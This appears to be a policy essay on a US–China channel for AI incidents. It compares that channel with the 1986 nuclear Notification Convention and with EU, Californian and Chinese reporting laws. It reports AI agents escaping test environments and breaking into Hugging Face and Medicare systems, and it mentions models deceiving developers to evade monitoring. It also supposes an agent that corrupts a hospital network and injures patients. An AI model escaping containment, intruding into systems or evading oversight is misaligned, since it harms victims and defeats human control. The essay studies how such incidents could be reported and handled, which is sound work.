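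Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, proposed a channel for AI incidents to the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that the American proposal covered AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, adds that the talks left out American limits on chip exports. Bessent said the next day that the two sides had agreed on an "incident line" and would now start discussing protocols. *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that the purpose of the protocols was to agree on the leading dangers. Bessent mentioned uncontrollable agents and hackers who work for no government.

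The White House announced the channel in a fact sheet at the end of President Xi Jinping's state visit, describing it as a channel for "SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. China confirmed the agreement the next day, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported a channel for "AI-related incidents". The difference is harmless unless somebody later argues that an incident involving a fairly simple agent did not count because the agent was not super-intelligent.

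The channel began in trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described the September meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, which helps start an agreement. But they are not the obvious people to call in an emergency, such as a hospital network failing at night, and a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt their contacts. Three days before Xi and President Trump met again in November, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

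Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that the wider dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that each side would be able to promptly warn the other about incidents involving its own models. This would put the burden of notification on the state where the incident starts, as the Notification Convention does.

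Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that, according to Bessent, they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military actions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this. Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not explain what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship.

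The next formal round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on a Taiwanese news site. Neither government seems to have announced any rules for the channel by early December. At least four matters remain open:

- Neither side has defined a "serious" incident. It might mean deaths, damage to essential services, or any break-in by an agent acting without permission.
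- Neither has named an office that must answer at any hour, or said what the receiving government should do after an alert.
- There is no deadline, not even a word like the convention's "forthwith".
- Nothing in the announcements obliges a company to tell its own government about an incident so that the government can pass on the warning.

The second gap matters because a line between two capitals is of little use if either side may leave it unanswered. This has caused trouble before. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined the call.

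### What companies must tell their governments

The Notification Convention could leave reporting inside each country to national law because governments already licensed nuclear plants. In the United States, for example, the operator of a nuclear power station must notify the federal regulator within an hour of declaring an emergency. Soviet plant managers also had to report to their ministries. Chernobyl's managers reported falsely, but Moscow still knew on the first morning that something had happened. A government whose AI companies have no such duty may not learn of an accident.

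The European Union has the most developed rules. Under its AI Act of 2024, companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". These are incidents that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

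The Act has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, but the EU has postponed most of the Act's duties for such systems until at least December 2027. The Act also excludes research and testing on a model before it reaches the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during a test, and lawyers could dispute whether the Act covers such an escape.

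The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. A 2022 federal law provides for victims of serious cyberattacks on critical infrastructure to report them within 72 hours, but a victim may not know that an AI company's agent was responsible. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A similar New York law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

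California defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke this behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state may forward reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. A warning from California to Beijing would therefore depend on a company judging that the incident qualified, a state official deciding to forward the report and a federal official deciding to use the channel.

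The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Six companies that signed its AI accord in September agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, and to announce by then how they would ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These controls might reveal an incident sooner, but none of the milestones CNA lists requires a company to report one to the government. Bessent wants developers to be liable for what their agents do, and has said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face attack. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but it may also discourage their lawyers from disclosing them.

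China's deadlines are much shorter. Rules in force since November 2025 require organisations that run computer networks to report all but the least serious cybersecurity incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to tell the police and the authority responsible for their sector. That authority must report the most serious cases to national level within another half hour. Most other organisations have four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, includes AI among the risks officials should prepare for.

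But the Chinese rules cover harm to networks, and are clearest when an organisation's own systems have failed. A laboratory might well conclude that it had nothing to report if its agent damaged computers abroad while its own systems were working normally. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, a Turkish report on a forum in Hong Kong, quotes the Chinese AI strategist Gong Ke as proposing compulsory incident reports modelled on those in civil aviation. If Gong thinks China still needs such a rule, its present rules probably do not cover every incident he wants reported.

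A government's intelligence services may notice an agent before its developer does, and a victim may publish what it knows, as Hugging Face did. But the developer holds the logs that show whose agent it was and what instructions it had. If the developer has not checked them, or has checked and said nothing, the government can truthfully tell its neighbours that it knows of no accident. Every state that answered the IAEA's enquiry about the traces of ruthenium found over Scandinavia in 2020 said much the same. A duty on governments to notify each other would therefore do little unless each government also required its companies to report accidents to it, with a shorter deadline than its own for notifying the other side.

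### What should trigger a warning

An AI agreement could adapt the convention's trigger, a release that crosses a border, to cover an agent that uses computers without authorisation in a different state from its developer. The requirement that the release could matter for safety abroad is harder to adapt. Countries apply radiation limits differently, but those limits have units, and there is no comparable measure of how dangerous it is for an agent to read a stranger's files.

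The Medicare breach in Australia shows why the choice of trigger matters. As far as anyone knows, the breach harmed nobody and disrupted nothing. The Californian definition would almost certainly not have covered it, and the European one probably wouldn't have either. A trigger based on unauthorised access would have covered it, while one based on actual harm would have excused OpenAI's delay in reporting it.

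An access trigger has the opposite fault, since it could produce far too many notices. Even a very low rate of misbehaviour across the billions of agent runs that OpenAI reviewed would overwhelm an emergency line. Two reporting speeds would probably be better. A government would send an urgent alert when an agent was still active abroad or had left behind something that could do further damage, because the other state could then act on the warning. It would report finished and harmless intrusions later, perhaps monthly.

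An accident that stays inside a laboratory does not fit either speed, since no other state would have anything to shut down. Other developers would still want to know about it, much as RBMK operators needed to know about the control rods. Such reports would fit better in the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects than on an alarm line. In a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Agreeing on those requirements would also give each side a clearer idea of what counts as a failure.

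In 1986, Austria, Italy and Switzerland tried to make a state's domestic emergency measures the trigger for notification, because other states could see them. The AI equivalent would require notice whenever a company shuts down a system or halts its training because an agent has acted without permission. Both are definite events, so nobody would have to estimate the harm first. As with the 1986 proposal, the drawback is that a company that must report these steps may wait longer before taking them.

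### Proposals for wider arrangements

In September 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Venice and called for "emergency preparedness agreements". National AI safety authorities would commit to registering advanced models, reporting incidents and preparing contingency plans. They would also agree on tripwires, which are signs of danger that oblige a developer to stop or take precautions. This covers much more than the Notification Convention, which places no limits on how a state runs its reactors. The wider scope would make an accident less likely but an agreement much harder to reach. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A duty only to warn would be easier to defend against that complaint, because it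 would not create an inspectorate or slow research.

A rapid-response network of AI safety institutes would help the victim of an accident, who may not understand what caused it. Each institute, usually a government body that tests advanced models, would keep a team on call. The institute in the developer's country would examine the model and its logs, while the one in the victim's country examined the damage. Together they might establish within a day or two whether the agent was still running and how to stop it. This arrangement is closer to the Assistance Convention than to the convention on notification. It would have helped Hugging Face, which could not identify the model behind its break-in.

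Nine governments and the European Commission founded an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, which gives them something to build on. But China was not a founding member, and the network was set up for research on testing, not for emergencies. Computer emergency response teams have more practice at handling emergencies across borders. Many of them, including the national teams of the United States and China, belong to a forum called FIRST, founded in 1990, and already exchange technical warnings without a summit. Governments could use these contacts to share the technical details of an AI incident and keep the political line for telling each other that it was an accident.

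### The 1986 treaty and present arrangements compared

| | Notification Convention | US–China channel | EU AI Act and code | California's law | China's cyber-incident rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered activity | Reactors, fuel-cycle plants, waste, transport, isotopes | "SI" or AI incidents, undefined | The most capable general-purpose models | Frontier models | Computer networks in China |
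| Trigger | Actual or likely release that may cross a border and could matter abroad | "Serious" incident, undefined | Death or other serious harm | Certain cases of injury, catastrophe or deception | Incidents above the lowest grade |
| Time limit | "Forthwith" | None published | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | Mostly 1 to 4 hours |
| Content | Nature, time and place first; cause, release and forecasts later | None published | What happened, the model's role and the remedy | Date, why it qualifies, a short description | System affected, damage, measures taken |
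| Recipient | Affected states and the IAEA | The other government | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | State emergency office or another authority | Sector authority, police or cyberspace office |
| Military exception | Notice of weapons accidents is optional | None published | Excludes purely military systems | Does not bind federal agencies | Separate rules for the armed forces |
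| Independent detection | Radiation monitors abroad | None | None | None | None |

Only the first two columns concern duties or promises between governments. The convention is vaguer about deadlines than most of the domestic laws, but it is the only arrangement in the table that obliges a state to warn a foreign country. European law allows the authorities to share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an agreement to protect it. This permits them to warn other countries but does not oblige them to, and many governments would want more than that.

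The last row matters because foreign radiation detectors gave the Soviet government a strong reason to expect that the accident would be discovered. No one runs a similar detection system for stray AI agents. The victim's own security staff are the closest equivalent, but the staff at Medicare noticed nothing.

### An agent in a hospital network

Suppose a company in California gives an AI agent a research task, and the agent leaves its test environment and breaks into the network of a large hospital in China. While searching for data, it corrupts records that the laboratories and operating theatres depend on. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances go to other hospitals, and the delay injures two patients.

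The hospital would have to report first, within one hour if it counts as critical infrastructure and within four hours otherwise. By the afternoon the Chinese authorities would know about the incident, but they would probably treat it as an ordinary criminal attack or a foreign intelligence operation. No published rule would require them to tell the US government. They could ask over the new channel whether an American model was involved, but the US government has no obligation to reply, and even US officials willing to answer honestly might not know.

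In California, the 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI took about nine days after the Hugging Face break-in to understand that its own agents were responsible. If this company took as long, it could lawfully wait until the 24th day to report. If it took 54 days, as with Medicare, it could wait until the 69th. The 24-hour rule would apply if patients were still in imminent danger when the company found out, but the first report might go to an American police force or public safety agency with no contacts in China.

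The company might also dispute that it had to report at all. The case falls within California's definition of a loss of control if the company accepts that it lost control of the agent and that the agent caused the injuries. If the hospital had coped without anyone being hurt, the company would probably have had nothing to report unless the agent had also deceived it in the way the law describes.

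Once a report reached the federal government, no AI agreement would require it to warn Beijing. Customary international law might, under the precedent of the Corfu Channel case. A government that knows an AI agent from its territory is out of control in a foreign hospital's computer systems is in much the same position as Albania was with the minefield in its waters, though this too is an argument by analogy and sets no deadline. Self-interest would be a stronger motive, because if the government stayed silent, the United States might be accused of attacking a hospital.

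If the hospital were an important one in Germany, EU cybersecurity law would require it to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. A developer that sells its models in Europe and follows the code would also have to report to the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved, if the disruption was serious and irreversible and the exclusion for testing did not apply. European officials might then hear directly from the company, without waiting for Washington. This works because American companies want European customers, so it would not work between the United States and China for a model that the developer does not offer in the other country.

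If the roles were reversed and a Chinese laboratory's AI agent disrupted an American hospital, Washington would depend even more on Beijing's goodwill. The laboratory might have no clear duty to report damage abroad, and an American regulator would have no leverage over it if it did no business in the United States.

A treaty modelled on the Notification Convention would change only the last step in these cases, by obliging the developer's government to pass on a warning at once. It could not make the company discover the accident sooner. To shorten the first nine days, governments would have to require developers to monitor their agents and to report a suspected escape before they were sure.

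### Objections and replies

Governments and companies will worry that an alert gives away secrets, especially the software flaw that the agent used, but much of an alert need not be sensitive. The equivalent of the convention's short first message would cover when the stray agent escaped, which addresses it was using, which foreign systems it had reached and how to cut it off. The sender could advise disconnecting a particular product without explaining the flaw. A skilled recipient might still work out the flaw, so this reduces the risk of revealing secrets but does not eliminate it.

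False alarms are a more practical difficulty. Companies often cannot tell at first whether an agent has done harm, so a short deadline would produce reports that turn out to be wrong. Between rivals, a mistaken alert could cause alarm or look like an attempt to find out how the other side responds. Early alerts will sometimes be wrong, but the sender can mark a first message as unconfirmed and withdraw it later, and regular tests of the line would show both sides what an ordinary message looks like. The risk of false alarms is also a reason to set a fairly high threshold for urgent alerts, at least in the first years.

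A company that reports its own accident may be giving evidence to prosecutors and injured patients. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since the 1970s American pilots have been able to report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty if they report within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents, so a similar one would not excuse a company whose AI agent had injured people. But a law could keep the report itself out of court and still let victims prove their case from other evidence. States could agree that a notice is not an admission of fault, or leave liability out of their agreement altogether, as the 1986 convention on early notification did.

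The hardest objection to answer concerns military use. Neither Washington nor Beijing will promise to report an accident with an AI system that its intelligence services use to break into the other's networks. An agreement could follow the 1986 compromise and make such notices optional, but the explosion at Nyonoksa gives little reason to expect many. The exception would also be harder to limit than it was for nuclear weapons. The convention limits it by listing types of facility, but a similar list would not separate military from civilian AI, because the same model can write a company's software and look for weaknesses in a foreign network. A better rule would probably cover every model that a company also offers to civilian customers, whoever was using it at the time of the accident, though both governments would probably resist this.
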